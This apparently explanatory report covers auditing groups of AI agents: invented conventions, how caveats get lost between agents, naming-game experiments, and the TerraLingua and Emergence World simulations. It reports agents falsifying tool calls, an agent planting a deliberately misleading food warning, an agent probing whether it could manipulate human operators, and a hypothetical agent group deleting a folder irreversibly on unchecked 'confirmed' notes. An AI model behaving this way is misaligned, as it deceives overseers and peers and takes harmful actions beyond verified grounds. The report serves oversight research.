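# Auditing groups of AI agents that coordinate through conventions and accounts of their own making

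## What an audit of agents with self-made conventions has to examine

An audit of AI agents examines what the agents did, what information they acted on, and whether the records support their reports. For a single agent, this mostly means reading the record of one run. Groups are harder to audit because agents that can read one another's notes may develop their own vocabulary, division of labour and shared beliefs about their situation, none of which a designer will have written down. An auditor who does not know this vocabulary or division of labour can misread a message, or fail to see why another agent obeyed it.

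In the best-documented case, from July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

### Agents, transcripts and shared stores

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The text it receives as input is its context. The model becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools that it uses in a loop to pursue a task. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes this loop. The model writes a request for an action, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context, which the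 model reads before choosing its next step.

An auditor needs both the transcript and the outcome of an agent's run, which Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats as separate things. The transcript is the full record of one agent's run, with its tool calls, their results and, where the operator keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. An agent may end its run by stating that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

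Agents form a group when their actions depend on what the others have written or done. They often have a shared store, a place that several agents can read and write, such as a message board, a wiki, a memory or a directory of files. One agent's output can become another's input there. For example, one agent writes a sentence to a file with a tool call. When a second agent later opens the file, the second agent's harness copies the sentence into its context, next to the operator's instructions and the results of that agent's own checks. The sentence can influence everything the second agent writes from then on.

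As Gunsilius and colleagues note, a model's parameters do not change during use, so it retains nothing between conversations and can use stored notes only when they are put back into its context. This helps the auditor, because whatever one agent learns from another during a task has to arrive as data that someone could have recorded. But the receiving agent does not get what the writer left out. For example, a doubt that an agent expressed only in its chain of thought normally stays in that agent's own transcript.

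### What a group can generate for itself

A convention is a way of writing or acting that no designer prescribed and that agents follow because other agents do. It may govern how to begin a message, what a label means or how to mark who owns a file. For example, agents on the OpenAI board began their messages with "zz".

An audit has to examine roles and authority, including who assigns work and who may veto it. Designers often fix these in advance. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which one agent plans the research and creates other agents to search in parallel. On the OpenAI board, no human had appointed a coordinator, but one agent sent out hundreds of work assignments, and agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage their shared infrastructure.

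A shared account is a description of the situation, written by agents, that later agents take as given and act on. The OpenAI agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained an answer, though OpenAI had set up no such check. (To say that agents believe something is shorthand here: they write it down as true, or act as though it were.)

Conventions, authority and shared accounts call for different evidence. The auditor can only study how agents use a convention, because it is neither true nor false. Authority exists as far as others comply, so the evidence for it is who obeyed whom. A shared account can be wrong, so the auditor has to compare it with the world. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth et al., 2026) argues that norms and hierarchies among agents can take shape in the record of their interactions and in documents they write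 together, where an observer can read them. It adds that such text can be deceptive or incomplete, and that observers should check it against other kinds of evidence.

### An example with four agents

Suppose a company asks four agents to free up storage space by deleting unneeded folders. The agents share a notes file. The company has not specified how to mark a folder as unneeded or who may approve a deletion. During the week, the agents develop a habit of writing "confirmed" beside entries on their lists.

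| Agent | What it read | What it wrote or did |
|---|---|---|
| Survey agent | Access logs for the past 30 days, in which nobody had opened the folder "records-2019" | Wrote: "records-2019 is probably unused. Logs cover 30 days only; yearly jobs not checked." |
| Notes agent | The notes file, which had grown too long | Shortened the entry to: "records-2019: unused." |
| Planning agent | The shortened notes | Wrote a deletion list with the line: "records-2019: confirmed unused, see notes." |
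| Deletion agent | The deletion list and the shortened notes | Deleted the folder |

In January the program that prepares the company's tax return looks for the folder and fails.

Someone reviewing any one of these transcripts alone would find a small lapse at most. The survey agent reported what it had seen and stated the limits of its search. The notes agent, whose job was to shorten the file, cut dozens of entries in the same way, most of them harmlessly. The planning agent cited a source that does contain its claim. The deletion agent looked for confirmation before taking a step it could not undo, and it found two entries that agreed.

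A reader has to compare all four to see that no agent ever confirmed anything. Three statements support the claim that the folder is unused, but they all rest on a single look at 30 days of logs. The planning agent wrote "confirmed" for anything it found in the notes, while the deletion agent took the word to mean that somebody had checked. The deletion agent also treated the planning agent's list as permission, which made the planning agent the group's approver without anyone deciding that it should be.

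A claim can lose its caveats and supporting detail through ordinary steps. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a long-running community of agents that summarise their own memory files when these grow too long. After enough summaries only the conclusion survives, and other agents can then build on it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that commercial memory tools rewrote a hedged remark as a flat fact, and that agents then responded to the confident wording rather than the source. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loss at a handoff, where an agent assigned to verify an answer receives a polished text without the uncertainty that should have prompted a closer look.

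### The auditor's questions

In the case of the deleted folder, an auditor has to find out what the group's terms mean, who first made the claim and on what evidence, who acted on it, whether the record is complete, and what would have led the group to act differently.

"Confirmed" is easy to misread because it looks like plain English. To learn what it meant in this group, the auditor has to collect the entries in which agents used it and compare each one with what its writer had done beforehand. If the writers had usually only read the notes file, the word meant "listed". Unusual wording that many agents share may not be a convention, because agents that run on the same model often make the same choice independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose an identical name for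 their branch of a code project. Agents must follow one another for there to be a convention, so the auditor should look for signs that an agent had seen the wording before using it.

A claim's provenance is the recorded history of who first made it, on what evidence, and through whom it passed. Here the claim was also a premise, a factual claim on which an agent's plan depends. Agent-to-agent citation, in which one agent uses another's statement as a ground for its own belief or action, lengthens a premise's history without strengthening the premise. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that restates a belief retrieved from shared memory adds agreement but no independent evidence. The paper's test system logs every read and write, but the log does not show which of the retrieved beliefs a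 new claim restates. In the example, such a log would prove that the planning agent had opened the notes file before it wrote its list, but not which line the agent was repeating, or whether it had some other reason for what it wrote.

An agent can read a claim without acting on it. Ten other agents might have opened the deletion list and done nothing. The auditor has to connect the entry to an action, for instance through a chain of thought that mentions the entry, and then check whether the action succeeded, since an agent can report a deletion as done when it failed.

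Gaps in the record can lead an auditor to blame the wrong agent. If the notes file keeps only its latest version, the survey agent's careful sentence is gone and the notes agent appears to have written the claim. The 30-day limit then survives only in the transcripts of the survey agent, which wrote it, and the notes agent, which read it before cutting it, if the company kept those transcripts. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a memory service that tracks who may read an entry, which version is current, where the entry came from and how it moves between agents. Outsiders usually have much less evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leave out the chain of thought. Investigators with privileged access can face gaps too. Most of the transcripts that METR examined lacked a little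 of the agent's activity, and some contained tool calls that the agents had falsified.

Reading alone rarely settles what would have changed the group's course, because it requires knowing about events that did not happen. An auditor can sometimes rerun an agent to find out. Gunsilius and colleagues reset and replay coding agents to measure how far an agent's choice of statistical analysis depends on the results it sees, and the same method would work on the deletion agent. The auditor could run it twenty times from a copy of the original files and twenty times with the survey agent's wording restored in both the notes and the list, then compare how often it deletes the folder. One rerun of each version would prove little, because a model's output is partly random. The method also requires access to the same model, and METR could not query the main model in the OpenAI incident because OpenAI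 had deactivated it.

Where a correction is made also matters, because restoring the doubt in the notes file achieves nothing if the deletion agent reads only the list. A check outside the chain, such as consulting the company's schedule of yearly jobs, would have stopped the deletion whatever the notes contained. In Kwon's tests, agents with a false memory likewise decided correctly once they could compare it with a reliable directory.

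### Designed protocols and invented conventions

Some groups communicate through a protocol that people designed. The Agentic AI Foundation lists four basic objects in A2A, a public standard for exchanges between agents: the agent card (a description of an agent and its abilities), the task, the message and the artifact (whatever the task produced). An early version of the specification, from Google, gives every task a unique identifier and a defined lifecycle. An auditor can check the traffic against these rules. A task that skips a required stage breaks the specification, even if the agents understood the rules differently.

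When agents invent a convention, the auditor has to infer the rule from their behaviour and then use it to judge the same behaviour. If one agent writes "confirmed" after a real check and the others write it after reading the notes, the auditor has no document to settle whether the exception is a mistake, a second meaning or the remains of an older, stricter usage.

A specification would have made the example much easier to audit. If the company had required agents to check the schedule of yearly jobs before writing "confirmed", and to link to the result, the planning agent's line would have been a clear violation. A reviewer could have found it in that agent's transcript without opening the other three.

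However, rules of this kind mostly govern form. A2A treats each agent as opaque, so other agents do not see its tools, memory or plan, and a correctly formatted message can still contain a false claim. Agents can also develop private conventions within a designed protocol, because they write the text of the messages. Still, defined inputs and outputs seem to help the agents as well as the auditor. Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble when they interact as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

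### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Controlled experiments are best for testing causes. Researchers can set up many similar groups, change one condition and see whether a convention still forms, but the tasks are usually short and leave the agents little freedom. Observers who follow a community for weeks see habits that no one asked for and that take days to develop. But they have no comparison group, which is why Kozobarich describes the AI Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment.

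A real incident can show what agents do when their operators never meant them to interact, and at a scale that experiments seldom reach. But it happens only once, and investigators have to work from whatever records survive. Tests of tracing methods avoid that difficulty because the researchers already know the right answer. Li and colleagues, for instance, fix in advance which of the agents' sources copy one another, then check a method's results against what they set up.

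Live monitoring gives evidence about whether anyone would notice a problem in time to act, and how many false alarms they would face. Intervention experiments give the most direct evidence about what can change a group's behavior. In these experiments, researchers change a rule, a role or part of the membership and observe what the rest of the group does.

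## Controlled experiments on how groups of agents form conventions

To show that agents follow a convention because others follow it, researchers need to give them a choice in which only agreement matters. Most use the naming game, in which agents earn points for picking the same arbitrary name as a partner. No name is better than another, so any agreement has to come from the agents' interactions or from a preference they shared at the start. Much of the research is about distinguishing these two causes.

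### How the naming game works

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for language models, and several later studies reuse their version. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2025. A group usually has 24 agents, all running on the same model. A program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks two agents at random.
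2. Each agent chooses a name from a pool, usually of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the two choices and the points to each agent's memory, which holds the agent's last five interactions. Older ones drop out.

The prompt describes a game between two players. It does not mention a group or a change of partner, and agents earn nothing for group-wide agreement. The program shuffles the list of names for each agent every time, so agents cannot coordinate by taking the first name.

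The table below shows example first rounds with four agents, A to D, and two names, Q and M. In round 1, the agents' memories are empty and they are about equally likely to choose either name. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chooses after the most common early histories, and the agents make its most likely choices in the later rounds. In the experiments, one pair plays at a time, but here both pairs play at once to keep the table short.

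| Round | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Q, B: M (mismatch) | C: M, D: M (match) |
| 2 | A: M, C: M (match) | B: Q, D: M (mismatch) |
| 3 | A: M, B: M (match) | C: M, D: Q (mismatch) |
| 4 | A: M, D: M (match) | B: M, C: M (match) |

In round 1, agent A chose Q and met M, so it switches to M with 95% probability. B chose M and met Q, so it almost certainly switches to Q. C and D matched on M, and each repeats it with 99% probability. In round 3, A and C stay with M. B has now failed with both names and picks M with 85% probability. D, which matched on M and then met Q, switches to Q with 84% probability.

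The measurements stop there, but M now makes up at least four of the six choices in every agent's memory. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), a study of naming games across seven model families, found that models tend to choose whichever name fills most of their memory. If the four agents do that, they all choose M in round 4 and keep matching, so after round 8 every memory holds only five matches on M. An auditor who read the agents' contexts then would find no sign that Q was ever in use, or that a chance match between C and D gave M its early lead.

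Agreement spreads because agents take into account older interactions as well as the latest one. If both agents copied their partner after every mismatch, they would swap names, and the group would have as many users of each name as before.

### A preference that appears only in the group

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded by newer models. Groups of each model settled on a single name. With ten names to choose from, all but the Llama 2 groups did so by population round 15. (Larger groups have more interactions per population round, so each agent gets about the same number of turns regardless of group size.) Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

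Some names were more likely than others to become the convention. When the pool held only Q and M, single agents with an empty memory chose each about half the time, yet most groups settled on M. The last two columns of this table come from another experiment, on committed minorities.

| Model | First choices of M by single agents | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to displace M | Committed agents needed to displace Q |
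|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The evidence for Claude is weaker than for the Llama models, since a fair coin tossed 40 times splits at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

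In Llama 3.1, the group's preference comes from how agents react to mixed experience. An agent that matched on Q and then met M gives up Q 94% of the time, while one that matched on M and then met Q gives up M only 84% of the time. The gap is wider among agents that have failed with both names. Those that tried M first return to it 85% of the time, but those that tried Q first return to it only 45% of the time. By their third interaction, agents choose M 56% of the time overall. Later partners are then more likely to match on M, which strengthens the preference. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction fine-tuning also leaned towards one name by its second interaction, so fine-tuning alone cannot be the cause.

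### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

A committed minority consists of members who keep to one convention whatever the others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues began with groups in which every agent's memory held only the same name, then introduced agents that always chose the other name. The whole group switched to that name when there were enough committed agents, but remained mixed when there were fewer.

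The number of committed agents needed to change a group's convention depended on the model and on which name the group already used. One committed agent among 48 moved Llama 3 groups from Q to M, but the reverse took six. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q with no committed agents. Committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group to displace M in Llama 2 groups. The Llama 3 figures are the least certain because they rest on three runs each, compared with ten for the other models. Laboratory experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%.

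Later measurements on other models confirm that no single threshold exists. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, tested four open-weight models. With one, a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of the group could replace one emotion word with another, while the opposite change took more than 63%. The threshold also varied with group size until groups were large. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that groups of 24 gave way to minorities of 20% to 40%, depending on the model, though two models held out even against 40%, the largest minority he tried.

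An auditor therefore cannot assume that a minority is harmless because it is below the figure found for human groups. A committed agent also need not intend to influence the others. In a group doing real work, an agent whose instructions prescribe a certain term could have the same effect.

### Whether the models recognised the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might have learned the outcome from their training data, which probably include research on such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it was. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the simulation code favours agreement, because it trims an agent's list of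 names after a match.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that the trimming rule is a standard part of the game and works only within pairs, whereas the experiment tests how pairs that start with different names reach a common one. They also asked several models whether the game was against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent that permanently kept its first successful name, as the models recommended, would make it harder for the group to agree. A player that merely recited the standard strategy also would not abandon an established name, but the Llama 3.1 groups did so without any committed agents.

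The reply is persuasive on collective bias, since nothing in the literature on coordination games would lead Llama 3.1 to prefer M to Q. It doesn't settle how much the wording of the prompt matters. Agents that recognise a coordination game may try harder to match than they would during ordinary work. If so, the experiments overstate how readily conventions form. Auditors face the same problem either way, because no designer prescribed the convention, even if training helped the agents reach it.

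### Why group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) asked whether a group's preference depends on its size. Querying a model for every choice would be impractical in a large group. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated groups by looking up these probabilities. Tests with live agents gave closely matching results.

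The researchers used GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words that carry social associations. Some groups of 24 exaggerated a preference that single agents already had. Others developed a preference where single agents had none, or settled on the word that single agents tended to avoid. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". The researchers call such departures "collective misalignment". The term means only that a group's choice differs from its members' initial preference, not that it conflicts with human values.

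Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. A pilot with ten agents would therefore end on "White" more than a quarter of the time, even though groups of 1,000 almost never do. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could even reverse the result. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups switched to "gay" only when they had six or more members.

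An equation for very large groups explains why chance stops mattering. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, where a state is one particular sequence of past choices. The share changes over time as follows:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after it meets an agent in state j. The first term subtracts the agents that leave state k when they interact, and the double sum adds those that enter it, over all possible meetings. The probabilities come from the measured choices, so the researchers had no parameters to adjust to make the equation fit.

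The shares stop changing when every memory holds only one of the two words. The researchers calculated whether each of these two end points is stable, meaning that a group would return to it after a small disturbance. For some models and word pairs, only one end point is stable, and large groups always finish there. For others, both are stable, and the starting position determines which one a large group reaches. Because all agents begin with an empty memory, every large group starts from the same position and reaches the same word. Chance can lead a small group to the other word, but its effects average out in a large group. For Llama 3.1 and the pair "less" and "more", neither end point is stable, and large groups never agree.

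Testing an agent in its initial state therefore does not predict what a group of such agents will do. A tester could in principle make the prediction from a single model, as this study did, but would have to test it with every memory an agent might have and then simulate the meetings. This is feasible with 1,365 possible memories, but not for agents that read a long message board, where the possible contexts are practically unlimited. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. New preferences still appeared and grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether the reversals also occur in that version.

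### Agreement without contact

Agents can also reach the same choice without influencing one another, as when agents in Anthropic's test gave their branches identical names. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this through focal points, the game theorist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out so clearly that people converge on them without communicating. In a simple case from the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues offered Llama 3 agents the whole alphabet. Most agents picked A before they had met any others, and groups settled on A too. By the end, such a group looks exactly like one that started with no favored letter and converged on M through interaction, so the two can be told apart only by the agents' first choices, made before any contact.

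Bin Tareaf tried to separate the two influences in groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names. When every agent saw the names in the same order, groups formed conventions with ten of the twelve models he tested. When he gave each agent its own order, seven of the eight models he retested still reached agreement every time, but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. He concluded that the agents had relied mainly on a shared preference for certain names, and began to negotiate once the new order disrupted it. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start, so a common list order cannot explain their results.

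His experiments also show how easily the prompt can change the result. Groups running on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described each agent's character in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. Groups running on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 never formed a convention under the standard prompt but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. A negative result from one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a group will not develop conventions.

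*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) reports that separate instances of one model, linked only by a one-way message, coordinated better than instances of different models.

### Convergence in open discussion

Agents in a naming game can only pick from a list. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, gave agents more freedom by asking groups of two, three or five different models to agree on short labels for 500 online comments on which human annotators had often disagreed. For each comment, the researchers ran discussions of one to five rounds in every group size, for a total of 7,500 discussions and more than 125,000 utterances. Each agent first proposed a label alone. The agents then took turns revising their labels, and after each turn the agent summarised its message in a sentence that all of them could read. These summaries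 made the setting more like a shared store than the naming game is.

The researchers measured convergence in several ways. Word overlap between the agents' labels generally rose each round and levelled off after the fourth. Agents also used fewer hedging words, such as "might", relative to assertive ones, such as "clearly". This measures their tone, not whether they had better grounds for their labels.

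The researchers also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the labels, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and compared each label's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than twice the first for a share 2^(−d) of the points, which is half of them on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Over the discussions, the estimate fell from 7.94 to 0.64 in groups of three and from 7.66 to 0.42 in groups of five, but only from 13.55 to 13.11 in groups of two.

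The dimension estimate depends partly on how many models contribute labels, since it was already much lower for five models than for two before any discussion. Near-duplicate labels can push the final value below one, the dimension of a line, because the distance from each label to its nearest neighbour is then almost zero. Every group also had at least two members, so the study cannot show how much an agent's labels would have changed if it had revised them alone.

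A falling dimension means that the labels became more alike. It does not show that the agents developed a private vocabulary, with meanings an outsider would not guess. The embeddings came from a separate model that places words according to their ordinary use, so it would put "confirmed" in the same spot whether the writer had checked a claim or just copied it, as in the case of the deleted folder. A group could therefore develop private meanings without changing this measure, and the measure can fall sharply even when everyone writes plain English.

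The agents lost distinctions in some discussions. In one, they began with labels that included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Compassionate Condemnation" and "Misguided Compassion", and all ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". But in another, several labels about the portrayal of women became "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept their common meaning. Word overlap rose steeply in both cases, so an auditor would have to read the early proposals to see whether the group had lost distinctions in reaching agreement.

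### From naming games to working groups

Agents with a shared store can see much more than a player in the naming game, which sees only its last five interactions. This difference can affect whether a group reaches agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size, which varied between models. Flint and colleagues point out that those agents had information about the whole group, whereas their own agents met in pairs and nearly always reached agreement, even in very large groups. Results from pairwise games may therefore not apply to a message board that all agents read.

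Most of these experiments also use one model at a time. *Who Is the Influencer?* ran naming games in groups that mix models and found that the stronger model's convention takes over, which suggests that auditors of such groups should look first at the most capable members' habits. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* extends the study of collective bias to debates. It predicts that a group becomes biased abruptly once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold, which depends on their initial bias and the randomness of their output.

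A more basic difference between agents at work and players is that the agents have a task besides reaching agreement. They may work for days, divide up the task and check files, and they are not rewarded just for matching another agent's wording. Experiments that change the instructions or shared memory of working groups come closer to these conditions.

The naming game also has no correct answer, so it measures how strongly agents are drawn to agreement when they have no evidence against it. Experiments on conformity to false claims test whether agents would give up a correct belief to match the others, which the naming game cannot show.

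## Agent communities observed over weeks

Researchers leave groups of agents running for days or weeks, then study the records to see what develops when agents can build on one another's work. In worlds built for research, the operators can log every action. Outsiders who find agents on public websites usually have only the posts and cannot always tell whether an agent or a person wrote them.

### TerraLingua and its AI Anthropologist

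*TerraLingua* (2026), a paper from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which texts can outlive the agents that write them. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They use energy at every time step and regain it by eating food. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or has lived for 100 steps, but before then it can spend energy to create offspring. At each step, an agent perceives only nearby cells, messages from nearby agents, and a short note it wrote to itself one step earlier.

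Agents can also leave artifacts, named pieces of text that stay in a cell. The text goes into the context of any other agent that enters the cell, so artifacts form a shared store that agents read by moving between cells. At step 2,603 of one run, an agent left an artifact ordering all agents to report to a certain cell. About a hundred steps later, an agent declared such mandates outdated in a "freedom manifesto", and a new order at step 2,790 included threats against agents that collaborated without authorisation. These texts prove that agents claimed authority, but an auditor would have to follow the agents' movements to learn whether any obeyed.

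A run can last 3,000 steps and produce thousands of artifacts, too many to analyse by hand. The lab's "AI Anthropologist" is a set of analyses in which Anthropic's Claude models read the logs without influencing the world. For each agent, a model tags events and patterns using a fixed list that includes cooperation, aggression and reproduction. It then checks its tags against the log and writes a short life history.

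A program links agents that met, exchanged messages, energy or artifacts, or were parent and child. It then sorts the agents into overlapping communities, and a model reads each community's combined logs. These communities are loosely defined, because links accumulate over the whole run and theft links agents just as a gift does. Two members may never have been alive at the same time. To find out whether members had learned a convention from one another, an auditor would still have to check who had been in contact with whom.

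The analysis of artifacts comes closest to tracing a shared account. A model scores each new artifact for novelty from 0 to 5, averaging five attempts. It then looks for the artifact's ancestors by reading what the creator had available when writing it, including the creator's memory, observations and reasoning. An older artifact counts as an ancestor if the new one reuses it, modifies it or refers directly to its ideas. The log can establish that the creator had seen the older text, but the model has to judge whether the creator drew on it, and that judgment can be wrong.

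Access to the agents' reasoning matters most when an artifact is false. One agent left an artifact called "FoodWarning1", which warned that food was sparse in the south. In reasoning that other agents could not see, it wrote that it wanted to mislead them and keep the path clear for itself. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) retells the episode but presents a similar admission as the artifact's own message. Someone who read only that post would think the agent had told the others it was misleading them.

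Because TerraLingua is a simulation, the researchers could also change one rule at a time and run each version five times. When agents could write artifacts but not read them, altruism became rarer and aggression reached its highest level in any version. Yet these populations lasted longer, 2,251 steps on average against 1,671 in the standard version, so shared texts helped agents cooperate but didn't help the population survive. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Agents told to be creative each wrote almost twice as many artifacts as agents in the standard version, but they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average. All the agents ran on one DeepSeek model, so the results may not apply to other models.

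### The planted scripture

In late July 2026, Cognizant opened a continuously running version of TerraLingua to the public. *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (Cognizant, 2026) reports that the lab planted a satirical scripture there to see what the agents would do with it. The scripture gave six commandments for ranking well with language models, a parody of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting web pages near the top of search results.

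Only eight agents read the original six rules. Over the following generations, agents copied, debated and rewrote them into more than 2,550 numbered practices. One sect claimed that content invoking mercy earned a 68% boost in ranking. A rival faction of 675 agents, which called itself the "Destroyers", eventually burned 98.6% of the accumulated scripture. A surviving text told readers to tell the truth, show their work and respect consent, and described these as "basic dignity" rather than "SEO tricks".

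Investigators rarely know where a shared account began. In this case the origin is known, so they could test a tracing method by giving it the late texts and checking whether it finds the planted one. Cognizant's post describes what happened using the logs and artifacts but does not report such a test. So few agents opened the original that nearly all of the 675 Destroyers must have known the doctrine from copies or from what other agents wrote about it. An auditor who looked only for agents that had opened the original would miss almost all of those it influenced.

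The starting point does not explain everything agents later added. In the same week, other agents in that world rebelled against breeding quotas and drew up formal consent agreements. The rule about respecting consent could have come from those agents, or from values the models had learned in training. Researchers could test this by running the world without the scripture, or with a different one, and checking whether agents still arrived at similar rules. The 68% figure would be a good premise to trace, since Cognizant mentions no measurement behind it.

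One lineage in this world wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations. A person added a copy of Omar Khayyam's *Rubaiyat* after the tradition was already established, and only five agents ever read it. A later reader who found the book there might well mistake it for the source of the poetry.

On *TerraLingua*, the page that introduces the public world, Cognizant promises that every observed behaviour comes from an authenticated agent. This rules out people posing as agents, but people can still supply the texts that agents read, as they did with the scripture and the *Rubaiyat*.

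### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for businesses, compared communities of agents running on different models. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents could vote on laws, write blogs, post on a billboard and trade credits, which they needed to recharge their energy. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Roles, rules and starting resources were the same in every town. The crime totals below come from the company's own report, also titled *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from the paper.

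| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The company ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad pattern, but it published figures for only one run of each. The totals are also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town when they break them down by agent. Even so, the large differences between the single-model towns probably come from the models, since the towns were designed to differ in nothing else.

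It is hard to tell which customs the agents invented. In the Claude town, agents passed twelve measures on the first day, which the paper describes as spontaneous. One was a tax on inaction, but Flora, the agent that proposed it, had a role description with instructions to push for taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive. Another measure required public research claims to be testable, but the agents' starting constitution already required proof for any claim of discovery. An auditor therefore has to read the agents' instructions before concluding that they invented a rule.

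The same check weakens one of Emergence AI's more striking claims. The company reports that an agent called Mira, without being explicitly programmed to, began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and test whether billboard posts could manipulate them. But Mira's assigned role was to run social experiments, set up trust tests and spread strategic information, so at most it extended that job from other agents to people.

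### Who wrote the rule that removed Mira

Mira became better known for its removal. The company's report states that Mira cast the decisive vote to remove itself, and quotes a diary entry in which it called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* places the episode in the mixed town, where Mira also voted to remove its partner after both had turned to arson. ThePrint quotes The Guardian's explanation that the removal was possible only because the agents had drafted an "agent removal act" on their own.

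The agents' power to remove a member was real, and it came from Emergence AI, which had built it into the platform. Any proposal that won 70% approval could remove an agent, and a Town Hall administrator, an AI agent belonging to the platform, would carry out the decision. The agents may well have drafted an act that used this power. Their starting constitution had no article on removal, so such an act would have given them their own rule for something the software already allowed. The company does not say in its report who wrote the rule.

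The diary is not enough to establish why Mira voted as it did. The agents' instructions encouraged them to keep diaries, record core beliefs and end each turn by naming a mood, so dramatic explanations are to be expected whatever the reason for the vote.

### An agent that never existed

Agents in the mixed town also came to share a false account. After several deaths, they proposed adding a new member called Lux, and the Town Hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux, who never appeared. They passed a welcome protocol, and two of them published a letter to the newcomer, saying that a fourth member would help the group withstand a faulty or dishonest one.

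Akkil and colleagues found the error by checking the platform's database. Lux was not on the list of characters and had never voted or acted. The agents' own writings would not have revealed the error, because the proposal, the protocol and the letter supported one another.

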